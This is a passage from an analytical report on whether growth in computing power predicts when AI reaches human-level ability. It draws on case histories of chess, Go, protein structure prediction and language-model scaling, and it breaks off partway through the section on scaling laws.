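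Erdil offered chess as a counterexample. In 1997 Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov but needed a supercomputer, while chess programs on ordinary computers were rated only 2400 to 2500. Erdil argued that those programs could also have matched the best humans if given orders of magnitude more time than the humans had.

*The New Chess World Champion* (2014) says that experts in about 2004 credited each doubling of speed with 50 rating points, and that by 2014 the estimate was closer to 30. As a rough calculation, suppose the program had to make up 400 points. At 50 points per doubling, it would need eight doublings, or 256 times as long for each move, so a three-minute move would take nearly 13 hours. At 30 points per doubling, it would take about three weeks.

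Deep Blue's design leads to a similar estimate. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what his chip did for one position. At 40,000 per position, the whole machine did the work of about 8 trillion instructions a second. If a good desktop computer of 1997 executed 400 million a second, it would have needed around 20,000 times as long, or about six weeks for a move that took Deep Blue three minutes and more than four years for a game of forty such moves.

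Another commenter doubted that more time would have helped so much, citing correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move. In this view, humans search more slowly than programs but choose what to search much better, so long thinking times favour humans. Memory also limited programs, because a personal computer of the period might have had only 16 megabytes, and a long search stops being productive when memory runs out.

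There is good evidence that human chess players gained more from extra time than computers did. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game in which each player had five minutes. Hsu notes that it took another 11 years for a computer to beat one at normal tournament speed. Viswanathan Anand, when he was ranked second in the world, lost to a program on a personal computer by 4½ to 1½ in fast games but beat it by 1½ to ½ in slow ones.

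Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that the programs on sale in 1996 were too weak to have much influence on correspondence games. Much later, strong players could still find winning plans that the programs could not. In one game, the programs of the time recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a dead draw, and Edwards found a different move that led to a win. Strong players kept this advantage until programs began to evaluate positions with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a formula written by hand. Because Edwards used computers to check his ideas, his games show that a person with a program could beat an opponent with a program, but they are weaker evidence of what a person could do alone.

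The two commenters were partly answering different questions. Erdil was comparing a program that has weeks with a human who has three minutes, whereas correspondence chess gives both sides more time. Erdil's claim could therefore be true even if humans won every correspondence game. It would be false if the program stopped improving before it reached Kasparov's level, but neither side cited a match that tested this. An older letter in *Chess and Computers* mentions an opinion among players that leaving a computer to analyse all night achieved nothing, but that is only hearsay.

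Erdil also suspected that the original claim was true by definition, because people tend to announce that AI can do a task when it beats good humans at normal speed. Nobody announced that computers had mastered Go when they played like decent amateurs, even if the same programs might have played superbly with a thousand times as long per move. If so, slow working prototypes may be fairly common but hard to find in the record, because nobody has a reason to run a chess program for six weeks to get one move. A forecaster in 1990 had no slow, champion-level program to observe and had to extrapolate from a fast, weaker one.

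### Brute force for Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The first player has 361 possible moves and the second has 360, so there are about 130,000 ways for the two players to make their first moves, compared with 400 in chess. Hsu estimated an average of at least 200 choices per turn over a whole game.

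Evaluation is an even bigger obstacle. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go the stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture them. A program may have to search between a thousand and a million positions to find out whether one group of stones will survive. There may be more than ten such groups on the board, and whether one survives can affect its neighbours. If ten groups all interact, evaluating one arrangement of stones could in the worst case require searching a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰, positions.

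In 2007, Hsu predicted that brute force of the kind used in Deep Blue could produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years. At the time, the best Go programs could not beat good human players, and the leading Go programmers thought little of brute force. Hsu pointed out that chess programmers had once thought little of it too.

He began with the size of the search. Deep Blue looked about 12 plies ahead, and alpha-beta pruning reduced the multiplier at each ply to roughly the square root of the number of moves. Go has nearly ten times as many moves per turn, so a 12-ply search would need about

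(√10)¹² = 10⁶

times as many positions. Hsu thought that a second technique, null-move pruning, would remove this factor altogether. The program imagines that a player passes, letting the opponent move twice in a row. If the player still has a good position after a shallow search, the program examines that line no further. Hsu estimated that the two techniques together reduce the multiplier to about the fourth root of the number of moves. For Go that is 200^(1/4), or about 3.8, which is lower than the 6.2 that alpha-beta alone gives for chess. A machine with Deep Blue's speed could therefore look 12 plies ahead in Go, though it could not properly evaluate the positions it reached.

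Hsu hoped to reduce the computation needed for evaluation by storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until something nearby changed. Go suits this technique better than chess does, because the board is large and many fights don't affect each other. He thought that, with luck, evaluating a final position might require searching no more than a thousand to a million extra positions. In the worst case, the machine would need to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

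He arrived at the millionfold speedup by multiplying three factors of about 100. A single chip made with the latest technology could be over 100 times as fast as the entire Deep Blue machine. Combining 480 such chips would give at least another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law would give the third. The resulting machine would search more than 100 trillion positions a second. His "gut feeling" was that one trillion positions a second, about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough.

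Most of the steps in Hsu's argument are reasonable, but the one about evaluation is very weak. When programmers had tried storing and reusing results in chess, the search became three or four times smaller, but the program slowed down by the same factor. Hsu had no Go program that showed the technique working. Without stored results, the number of positions that evaluation requires could rise from a million towards 10⁶⁰, and no hardware could make up the difference. He also had to assume that top Go players look about as far ahead as top chess players.

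His evidence was therefore different from in 1990, when he had Deep Thought, a strong chess machine with a measured slope. For Go he had a design and a slope taken from chess. In this report's terms, brute-force Go in 2007 was closer to an unbounded solution than to a partial prototype, and his graduate students were only starting to build the parts that would test it.

### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo

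Other programmers already had a better partial prototype. *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog reply to Hsu, accused him of reviving the old Deep Blue model and called Monte Carlo methods the most promising direction. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, published a decade after Deep Blue's victory, reported that a new Go algorithm could challenge strong human players.

A Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity by random sampling. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program doesn't try to judge a Go position directly. It plays the game out to the end many times with random moves and counts how often each side wins. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, the computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto describe four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

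1. Starting from the current position, follow the branches of the search tree to a position that needs more study.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Record the win or loss for every position on the path back to the start.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

If the program wins 73 percent of random games that begin with one move and 54 percent of those that begin with another, the first move is probably better. The program divides its effort between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. At the end it usually plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins out of 100,000 are more reliable evidence than seven out of ten. The procedure needs only the rules of the game, which removes the problem that had threatened Hsu's plan. Longer searches also give better estimates, so the method can use extra compute.

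Go programs improved rapidly after researchers introduced these methods in about 2005. In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. The full board was much harder. By 2014 the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional on it, but only with a four-stone advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues rated the best programs as very strong amateurs. They wrote that progress had slowed over the previous few years, but they still expected that adding small amounts of Go knowledge to the random games would eventually bring programs to the level of the best humans.

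A forecaster in 2014 who had only this record to go on would have had reason to think that the method could reach the highest level on the full board, since it had already done so on the small one, but that getting there the same way might take a long time, since progress had slowed. Larger computers were not an obvious solution. In 2008 the team behind another program, MoGo, had moved it to a supercomputer, and according to an expert whom Thompson and colleagues quote, people expected this kind of extra hardware to make a program only slightly better.

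The breakthrough came from AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned AI company DeepMind. It kept the tree search but added two neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. One network suggested promising moves and the other estimated which side was winning, kinds of judgement that nobody had managed to write down as a formula. Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), a collection of expert reactions, includes the view that AlphaGo was the first clear hybrid of deep learning and a search algorithm.

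Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that a version of the program running on a single machine won 499 of 500 games against the best other Go programs. It also beat them after giving them four free moves at the start, the same advantage Crazy Stone had needed against a professional. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom many considered the best player of all time, 4–1.

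AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol more than a year before Hsu's deadline of October 2017. Hsu's hardware estimate was also fairly close, but mostly by coincidence. His guess was about 5,000 times Deep Blue's computing power, and Thompson and colleagues calculate that the AlphaGo that played Lee used at least 7,500 times as much. But AlphaGo used its hardware in a completely different way, and some of the most important computing took place in training, before the games began.

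Under the strict scoring rule, Hsu's plan was a false alarm, because computers gained the ability but not through more compute for brute-force search. The Monte Carlo programs are harder to score, because they were real partial prototypes and AlphaGo kept their search. One could reasonably count them as a hit for the general approach, but their progress had been slowing until DeepMind added neural networks. Compute mattered in 2016, partly because training neural networks takes a lot of it, but nobody had shown that the programs of 2014 would have beaten Lee Sedol on AlphaGo's hardware.

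### What the forecasters expected

Most experts thought Go would take much longer. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. Schaeffer, an expert on game-playing programs, said in 2014 that ten years earlier he had not expected to see this in his lifetime, but that he now thought it might happen soon. Google wrote in January 2016 that experts had predicted it would take at least ten more years.

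| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will surpass humans at chess within 10 years | Took 40 years |
| Kasparov, 1988 | No computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | One did ten months later |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | A machine may beat the chess champion as soon as 1992 | Took until 1997 |
| Hut, 1997 | Computers may need a hundred years or more to win at Go | Took 19 years |
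| Schaeffer, about 2004 | Computers will not beat top Go players in his lifetime | Took about 12 years |
| Hsu, 2007 | A champion-level Go machine is possible within 10 years | Took under 9 years |

Hsu's forecast was better than the others, and he was the only one on the list who started from a machine's speed and worked out how much more was needed. This is some evidence for using compute to make forecasts, but six famous forecasts are not a fair sample.

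The New York Times article had also called the brute-force approach powerless against Go, which was largely correct, but Hut's predicted date was wrong by eighty years or more. Hsu predicted the date correctly but expected the wrong method to succeed. The pessimists had good reasons to think that one approach would fail, but they treated these as reasons to think that every approach would take a very long time. Hsu's mistake affected his forecast less because he expected so much more computing power that several methods had a chance to benefit from it, including some he wasn't counting on. Growth in compute is therefore somewhat more useful for predicting that an ability will arrive than for predicting which method will produce it.

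### Ten times the computing power

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how strongly compute and playing strength are related across many programs by collecting each program's rating and the computing power it used. Their chess data run from 1957 to 2019. They took early ratings from games against humans and later ones from the computer championship, because by then humans could no longer compete. For Go, they used programs from 1990 onwards and calculated each program's rating from the rank of its human opponents and the number of handicap stones.

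| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the regression | 31 | 104 |
| Elo gain with ten times the computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of the variation in rating that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line | 180 Elo | 396 Elo |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 95% |

The chess figure is close to what engineers had found. If each extra ply adds 200 points and takes six times the work, ten times the computing power adds 257 points. The Deep Blue team used a planning figure of 200.

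The lines are less useful for setting dates, because even a forecaster who knew the slope exactly could easily have been off by five years. A typical Go program lies about 400 points above or below the line. At 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, that gap equals about a 40-fold difference, or five and a half years of growth. In chess the typical error is smaller, but computing power grew more slowly, so it also comes to a little over five years.

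A more basic problem is that each regression pools programs that used different methods at different times. Suppose that ten times the computing power adds 100 points to any given program, and that in the time computers take to become ten times faster, programmers invent better methods worth another 142 points. A regression would then give a slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and computing power would seem to explain nearly all of the variation, although more than half of the improvement came from better methods. Running an old program on a computer ten times faster would add only 100 points.

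These numbers are invented but plausible. The 2014 estimate of 30 points per doubling of speed implies about 100 points for a tenfold increase, and the earlier estimate of 50 points implies 166. Both are well below 242. They apply to programs that were already very strong, whereas the regression includes beginners, so part of the difference may be because extra speed adds fewer points at higher levels of play.

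Thompson and colleagues added to the problem by measuring computing power in chess as the number of positions a program searched each second. If a programmer rewrote the code to search twice as many positions per second on the same computer, that would count as a doubling of computing power.

Thompson and colleagues accept that two trends rising together don't normally show that one caused the other. As they do for weather forecasting, they rely mainly on engineers' own tests of whether more computing power helps. They also note that builders of chess and Go machines spent more over time, because their use of computing power grew faster than its price fell. This would have been a waste of money unless they had good reason to think it helped. Thompson and colleagues make an exception for chess after 1997, because spending on hardware fell once computers had beaten Kasparov.

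Both arguments make it very likely that compute helps, as Slate and Atkin had already found, but they don't show that its effect is as large as 242 points. Spending is especially hard to interpret in Go. Hardware costs jumped in 2008, when the MoGo team used a supercomputer, and again with AlphaGo. In both cases the developers had a promising new method and then bought a great deal of computing to run it. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because better methods led people to use more compute.

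In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues apply a stricter test that compares changes in computing power with changes in rating, which removes any steady trend that the two share. For Go, the gain from ten times the computing power falls slightly, to 209 points. For chess it falls to 93, with a margin of error that includes zero. Thompson and colleagues describe the relationship as statistically significant in every field they studied, but the chess result misses the usual 5 percent threshold. Errors in the data tend to push such estimates towards zero, so 93 may be too low. The Go figure is more certain, but the test can't separate the effects of hardware and methods when both improve sharply at the same time, as they did with AlphaGo.

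An experiment that changes only the computer avoids most of these difficulties. Slate and Atkin did this informally when they moved their program to a supercomputer, and programmers have since done the reverse by running modern chess programs on computers from the 1990s.

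## Historical record: protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so for half a century they wanted a program that would work out the shape from the sequence. By 2011 two kinds of program could do this for some small proteins, using a great deal of computing. In 2020 a program called AlphaFold 2 did it for most of the proteins in a blind test, but like AlphaGo, it used a different method from the slow programs that came before it.

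### Folding a chain and predicting its shape

*Principles and Overview of Sampling Methods for Modeling Macromolecular Structure and Dynamics* distinguishes two tasks that people often both call "protein folding". Research on folding aims to find the series of movements that takes a loose chain to its final shape. Structure prediction aims to find only the final shape, by any method that works. A correct simulation of folding therefore also gives the shape, but a program can predict the shape without revealing anything about how the chain reaches it.

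Since 1994 researchers have tested their predictions of protein structures in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and independent judges compare the predictions with the measurements. One common score runs from 0 to 100. Researchers also report the typical distance between matching atoms in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

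Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a moderate-sized protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. A program that tried them all would be an unbounded solution, even further out of reach than Shannon's search of chess. The fastest proteins fold in millionths of a second, so real folding evidently doesn't go through every configuration. Forces between atoms push the protein chain towards stable arrangements, which have low free energy, and most proteins probably settle in the one with the lowest. A programmer can either simulate this physics or search for the lowest-energy shape in some other way.

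### Anton and the physics of folding

In a molecular dynamics simulation, the computer calculates the force on every atom in the protein and the water around it, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes hundreds of billions of steps. The steps have to run in order, which limits how much extra machines can speed up a single run. D. E. Shaw Research, a company in New York, therefore built Anton, a supercomputer designed for this one kind of calculation.

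*Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (Shaw, 2010) reports that before Anton, the longest published simulation of a protein in full atomic detail covered 10 microseconds and took more than three months on a supercomputer. It simulated FiP35, a small protein that folds in about 14 microseconds in the laboratory, but the simulated protein never reached the right shape. Researchers later attributed this failure to the force field, the set of formulas for the forces between atoms. Shaw's team used an improved force field, and FiP35 folded to within about one ångström of its measured shape after 38 microseconds. The older run may have been too short to succeed even with a good force field, but a longer run with the old one would probably have failed too.

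A year later, the company's *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen 2011) described simulations of twelve proteins with between 10 and 80 amino acids. Each run covered between 100 microseconds and one millisecond. The runs totaled about 8 milliseconds, during which the chains folded or unfolded more than 400 times. For eight of the twelve proteins, the most typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms of the measured one. One protein on the original list did not hold its known shape in the simulation, so the team replaced it with a relative.

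Anton was a slow working prototype of folding for small, fast-folding proteins. It was only a partial prototype for predicting the shapes of proteins in general, because many proteins are several times longer and fold far more slowly. Some specialists expected faster hardware to help there too. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* (2014) describes machines of this type as perhaps the most promising advance in refinement, the task of improving an existing, roughly correct model. It adds that, with better force fields, these machines could now ease the main problems to some extent.

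Raval and colleagues (2012) had already tested this idea in *Refinement of protein structure homology models via long, all-atom molecular dynamics simulations*. They simulated 24 proteins from recent CASP contests for at least 100 microseconds each, over a hundred times longer than earlier attempts at refinement, to find out whether simulated time or the force field was the limit. *Can molecular dynamics simulations improve the structural accuracy and virtual screening performance* reports that the models drifted further from the true shapes. This was a clear warning to forecasters that giving the same method a hundred times more compute could make its predictions worse.

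The likely reason is that the folded state of many proteins is only slightly more stable than the unfolded one. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* (2012) points out that even a small error in the force field can make some other arrangement the most stable. A longer run gives the chain more time to reach that wrong arrangement.

### Rosetta and the argument for more searching

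Rosetta, a program from the biochemist David Baker's group at the University of Washington, makes no attempt to follow the chain's real movements. It searches for a low-energy shape in four steps:

1. Build a rough model of the chain from short fragments of known protein structures, swapping fragments at random and favouring changes that lower the energy.
2. Put in every atom, then make small random twists and rearrange the side chains (the parts that stick out from the backbone) to lower the energy further.
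3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times or more, from different random starts.
4. Choose the model with the lowest energy.

*Toward High-Resolution de Novo Structure Prediction for Small Proteins* (Bradley 2005) reported the group's predictions for 16 proteins of 49 to 88 amino acids. Each prediction took about 150 days of processor time. For five proteins, the lowest-energy model was within 1.5 ångströms of the true shape, remarkable accuracy at the time. For eight more, at least one of the leading candidates had the right overall fold, but the atoms inside didn't fit together properly.

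The group also had a good argument about why the other predictions had failed. When they started Rosetta from the true shape and let it make small adjustments, the resulting energy was generally lower than that of nearly all the models Rosetta had found by itself. Rosetta would therefore have identified the right answer by its energy if the search had found it. Bradley's team named searching as the main bottleneck and expected large proteins to need orders of magnitude more computing. In *The Roles of Entropy and Kinetics in Structure Prediction* (2009), Bowman and Pande, at Stanford, agreed that Rosetta's detailed energy formula could identify true shapes and that the search had great difficulty reaching them.

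Baker's group recruited volunteers to run Rosetta on their own computers, in a project called Rosetta@home. By 2009 it had more than 150,000 machines, about half of them available at any time. Kim, Blum and colleagues (2009), in *Sampling Bottlenecks in De novo Protein Structure Prediction*, used this network on 32 small proteins. They wrote that the problem was "in principle solved modulo sufficient computing power", which is the positive form of the inference in almost its purest form. Their results were more mixed:

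| Result of the search | Proteins | Prospects for more searching |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest-energy model was within about 2 ångströms of the true shape | 9 | Already successful |
| The true shape had lower energy than any model found | 17 | More searching might find it |
| A wrong model had lower energy than the true shape | 6 | More searching would not help |

The sample was also favourable, because the group had picked proteins for which Rosetta could already get within 4 ångströms. Even so, more searching lowered the average error for only nine of the 17 proteins in the middle row.

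Kim and colleagues then estimated how much searching the difficult proteins would need. They noticed that Rosetta usually got most of a chain roughly right but almost never got one to three critical details right, such as the angle of the backbone at a single amino acid. They called these details linchpins. The chance of success in one run is

P(true shape) = P(linchpins right) × P(true shape, given that the linchpins are right).

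The researchers measured the second factor by forcing the linchpins to be right and rerunning Rosetta. For the hardest protein, the two factors were 3.6 in a million and 472 in a million. Their product is about 1.7 in a billion, or one success in 588 million runs. The researchers concluded that brute force could not succeed.

That may have been too pessimistic. One of the nine successes had already taken nearly 3 million runs, and 588 million is about 200 times as many, a gap that fewer than eight annual doublings would close. Of the 16 proteins with an estimate, only two needed more than ten million runs. On these figures, volunteers' computers might have solved most of this group of small proteins by the late 2010s.

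Larger proteins can need far more runs because each additional linchpin multiplies the work. If a longer chain has one more independent linchpin that comes out right in one run out of a hundred, the search needs a hundred times as many runs. With two more, it needs ten thousand times as many. The work grows exponentially, as in Shannon's chess search, though nobody could say exactly how fast. The estimates also required knowing the true shape, so for an unknown protein the group could only extrapolate from similar known ones. And some shapes may have been beyond the reach of Rosetta-style searches, however long they ran. *Reliable Generation of Native-Like Decoys Limits Predictive Ability* (2019), a study of other programs that assemble fragments, found that in difficult cases none of the low-energy shapes the search could reach was close to the true one.

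The energy formula was a bigger problem than the early papers suggested. In *Four Small Puzzles That Rosetta Doesn't Solve*, Das (2011) tested Rosetta on four structures small enough to search thoroughly. In all four, it found wrong shapes with lower energy than the true one. For a protein of 20 amino acids, increasing the number of models from 20,000 to as many as a million produced no significantly lower energies. Das suspected that the difficulty of searching had hidden the formula's errors in larger proteins. A forecaster who accepted in 2005 that searching was the main limit would have been right about most of the failures seen by then, but wrong to assume that better searching would remove the rest.

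### AlphaFold 2 and related sequences

*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that CASP scores rose slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016 and that the hardest proteins remained out of reach. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold brought a jump in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, a completely redesigned system, brought a larger one in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant. According to *Where to From Here?*, about 70 percent of the predictions were at least as accurate as laboratory measurements. John Jumper, the 2021 paper's first author, had earlier worked on the Anton simulations.

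Much of AlphaFold 2's information comes from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. The two positions tend to change together, so comparing related sequences from many species can show which parts of the chain are close to each other. *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (2011) proposed this as a way around the search problem in the same year as Anton's twelve proteins. Such information could also improve the older methods. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* (2018) describes simulations that accurately predicted the structures of some small proteins at CASP once researchers added guesses about which amino acids touch.

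AlphaFold 2 turns a sequence into a shape as follows:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. If it finds known structures of similar proteins, it can use those as well.
2. It sets up two tables of numbers, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of amino acids in the chain.
3. A neural network with 48 blocks updates the two tables, each with information from the other. Some of the updates work on groups of three amino acids, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C.
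4. A second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at the same point and moves and turns each one into place. It can leave gaps in the chain while it does so, which lets it correct every part at once.
5. The whole network repeats the process several times, starting from its previous result, and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

DeepMind trained the network on the public archive of measured protein structures, which covers around 100,000 different proteins. It then used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on those and the measured structures.

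This took a lot of computing, but it had to happen only once. Thompson and colleagues put the newest system in their data at 12.2 trillion gigaflops, or about 10²² operations. Predictions are fairly quick. In tests for *SpatialPPIv2* (2025), on a machine with four high-end graphics processors, AlphaFold 2 averaged 96 minutes per protein complex, and its successor AlphaFold 3 averaged 23. Rosetta had needed 150 days of processor time for one small protein, but a 2005 processor did far less arithmetic per day than these graphics processors, so the times don't show that AlphaFold 2 used fewer operations per prediction.

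A faster Rosetta or Anton would not have become AlphaFold 2 either. Rosetta tries out thousands of random shapes and picks the one with the lowest energy, and Anton calculates the forces that fold the chain, but AlphaFold 2 does neither. It uses a physical force field only at the very end, to fix impossible bonds and overlapping atoms, and Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the predictions more accurate.

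### A line through five systems

In their study of computing power, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the CASP protein structure contests and found usable figures on computing for only five systems, including AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. Across the five, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 6.7 points on the 100-point CASP scale, and computing explained 87 percent of the variation in scores.

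With only five data points, the slope is very uncertain. The standard error Thompson and colleagues give implies a 95 percent range from about 2 to about 11 points per tenfold increase in computing. If a system needs another 20 points to be useful, its developers might need anywhere from 60 to nine billion times as much computing, which would take between six and 33 years at one doubling a year. One of the five computing figures is also a guess. DeepMind had not published the computing used for the first AlphaFold, so Thompson and colleagues took the figure for another program and multiplied it by four.

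Even a precise slope wouldn't show what any one method would have gained from more hardware alone, because the five systems differed in method as well as in compute. The slopes for chess and Go have the same weakness.

An appendix to the same study describes an experiment that tests this. The Rosetta@home group kept the program the same and varied only how many models it produced for each protein. On the hardest proteins, ten times more computing raised the score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 of a point out of 100. (The accompanying text gives 3 percent, which doesn't match the table.) The gain was 0.8 of a point for proteins of medium difficulty and 0.6 for easy ones. At 0.3 of a point for each tenfold increase, a million times more computing would have added less than two points. The best score at CASP rose by about 19 points between 2018 and 2020, from 65.7 to 85.1, according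 to *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins*.

Computing power explained 77 percent of the variation in this test on hard proteins, but it made almost no practical difference. A tiny effect can explain most of the variation when nothing else changes, so the 87 percent in the main result doesn't show that computing power has a large effect either.

The Rosetta@home slope may understate what an enormous search could do. A prediction can improve suddenly when the search first finds a shape close to the true one, and an average over modest searches would miss that. But nobody had yet seen the slope steepen this way for hard proteins, so relying on it would have been a gamble.

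### False alarm or early sign

By the strict rule, both prototypes were false alarms for general structure prediction. The ability arrived, but not because of more compute for molecular dynamics or Rosetta. Molecular dynamics was a hit on the narrower task of simulating folding. Simulations went from a failed 10-microsecond run to repeated folding of twelve proteins within a few years, mainly because of Anton's faster hardware, though improved force fields were also necessary.

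The prototypes deserve some credit for showing that the task was possible, since they predicted shapes from sequences with atomic accuracy, at least for small proteins. But biologists had known since the 1960s, from laboratory experiments, that a protein's sequence determines its shape. AlphaFold 2 also uses the sequences of related proteins, and Rosetta's success on small proteins was no evidence that those sequences would contain enough information to predict the shapes of large ones.

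The best early sign was probably the work on related sequences from 2011 onwards. It was a partial prototype of the approach that eventually succeeded, much as Monte Carlo programs were in Go. It needed more compute, but also better network designs and more data. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (2025) credits the growth of the archive of measured structures, through decades of laboratory work, with making ambitious machine learning possible in this field. A forecast based only on the price of computing would leave out this growth in data.

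AlphaFold 2 also fits awkwardly with the AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In notes on Sutton's essay, Nielsen quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who attributes rapid progress in protein folding to a combination of machine learning and knowledge of the subject. The updates on groups of three amino acids are a good example of this combination. Sutton could correctly reply that learning from data still beat the hand-written energy formulas.

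### Folding pathways

AlphaFold 2 did not solve the other task, finding out how a chain folds. *Topological bio-scaling analysis as a universal measure of protein folding* (2022) compares methods and lists AlphaFold as fast but unable to show the intermediate stages, and molecular dynamics as slow but able to show them. Researchers were still using the two together in 2025. *In Silico Characterization of ADAR1* (2025), a study of a human enzyme, started with models partly based on AlphaFold and simulated their movements for 100 and then a further 800 nanoseconds. That is long enough to see whether a model is stable, but about a thousandth of the millisecond that Anton reached in 2010.

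Compute still limits simulations of slow folding, at least partly. If a protein takes a second to fold, a simulation must be a thousand times longer than Anton's longest runs in 2011 to show it folding once. Showing it fold ten times, the minimum for each protein in the 2011 set, requires a simulation ten thousand times as long as those runs, or about 13 annual doublings. Larger proteins also have more atoms, so each step takes more computation.

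Longer simulations could still be wrong. In Anton's simulations, FiP35 unfolded at a temperature about 40 degrees higher than in the laboratory, although its folded shape was nearly perfect. Folding pathways are also harder to check than folded shapes, because experiments generally reveal only the stable states and the slowest stage between them. If two force fields produce the right final shape by different routes, running them on a faster computer won't show which route the real protein takes.

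## Historical record: language models

A language model estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers build today's chatbots and coding agents on language models, and Anthropic built the model behind the Riemann proof the same way. Much of the compute goes into producing the model, so nobody in 2019 could have run a slow version of a 2026 system, but people could measure how much models improved as they grew.

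### From counting words to GPT-2

Early language models predicted the next word by counting. To predict what follows "the cat sat on the", such a program looks up how often each word came after those five words in a large collection of text. More text gives better counts, but sequences quickly become too rare to count as they get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five words, and almost none of them occur in any collection. Gwern (2020) notes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that counting programs can memorise ever larger chunks of text but fall behind on tasks such as closing brackets and quotation marks.

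A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to them so that the network assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next in its training text. What it learns from one sentence can improve its predictions for similar ones. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

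OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the text of web pages, not to do any particular task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues reasoned that web pages contain natural examples of many tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English meaning, and that a model might learn the tasks because doing so helps it predict the text. They got summaries by adding "TL;DR:" after an article, and translations by first giving the model a few example translations.

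| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that searched documents |
| Answer questions about a passage | 55 out of 100 | 89 for people |
| Translate French into English | 11.5 out of 100 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Summarise news articles | 21.4 out of 100 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |

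The factual questions were hard. Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, tried 100 of them and reported a score of 17, including three he had missed but thought he should have got. Even so, he and his colleagues described GPT-2's results on such tasks as "still far from use-able".

Giving GPT-2 more time to run would not have improved its text. It does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word, about two operations per parameter, so a computer a thousand times faster would produce the same text a thousand times sooner. Users could generate more samples, but someone still had to pick out the good ones. OpenAI reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample, and that about half were reasonable on familiar subjects. GPT-2 was a partial prototype, and improving it required more training compute.

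Radford and colleagues had trained four models. The largest, GPT-2, had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest and answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly. The next model, GPT-3, had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. A forecaster could have assumed that every 13-fold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points to the score, or that it multiplies the score by 5.3. Both assumptions fit the smallest and largest models equally well, but the first would have led to a prediction of about 10 percent for GPT-3 and the second to nearly 90 percent.

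### A power law for prediction error

The models' prediction error was much easier to extrapolate. Researchers measure it as loss. For each token, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and calculate minus its natural logarithm, then average the results over a long text. Hestness and colleagues had studied in 2017 how the error of several kinds of neural network changes with the size of the network and its training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models falls as a power of training compute. For GPT-3, Gwern gives the formula

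*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048).

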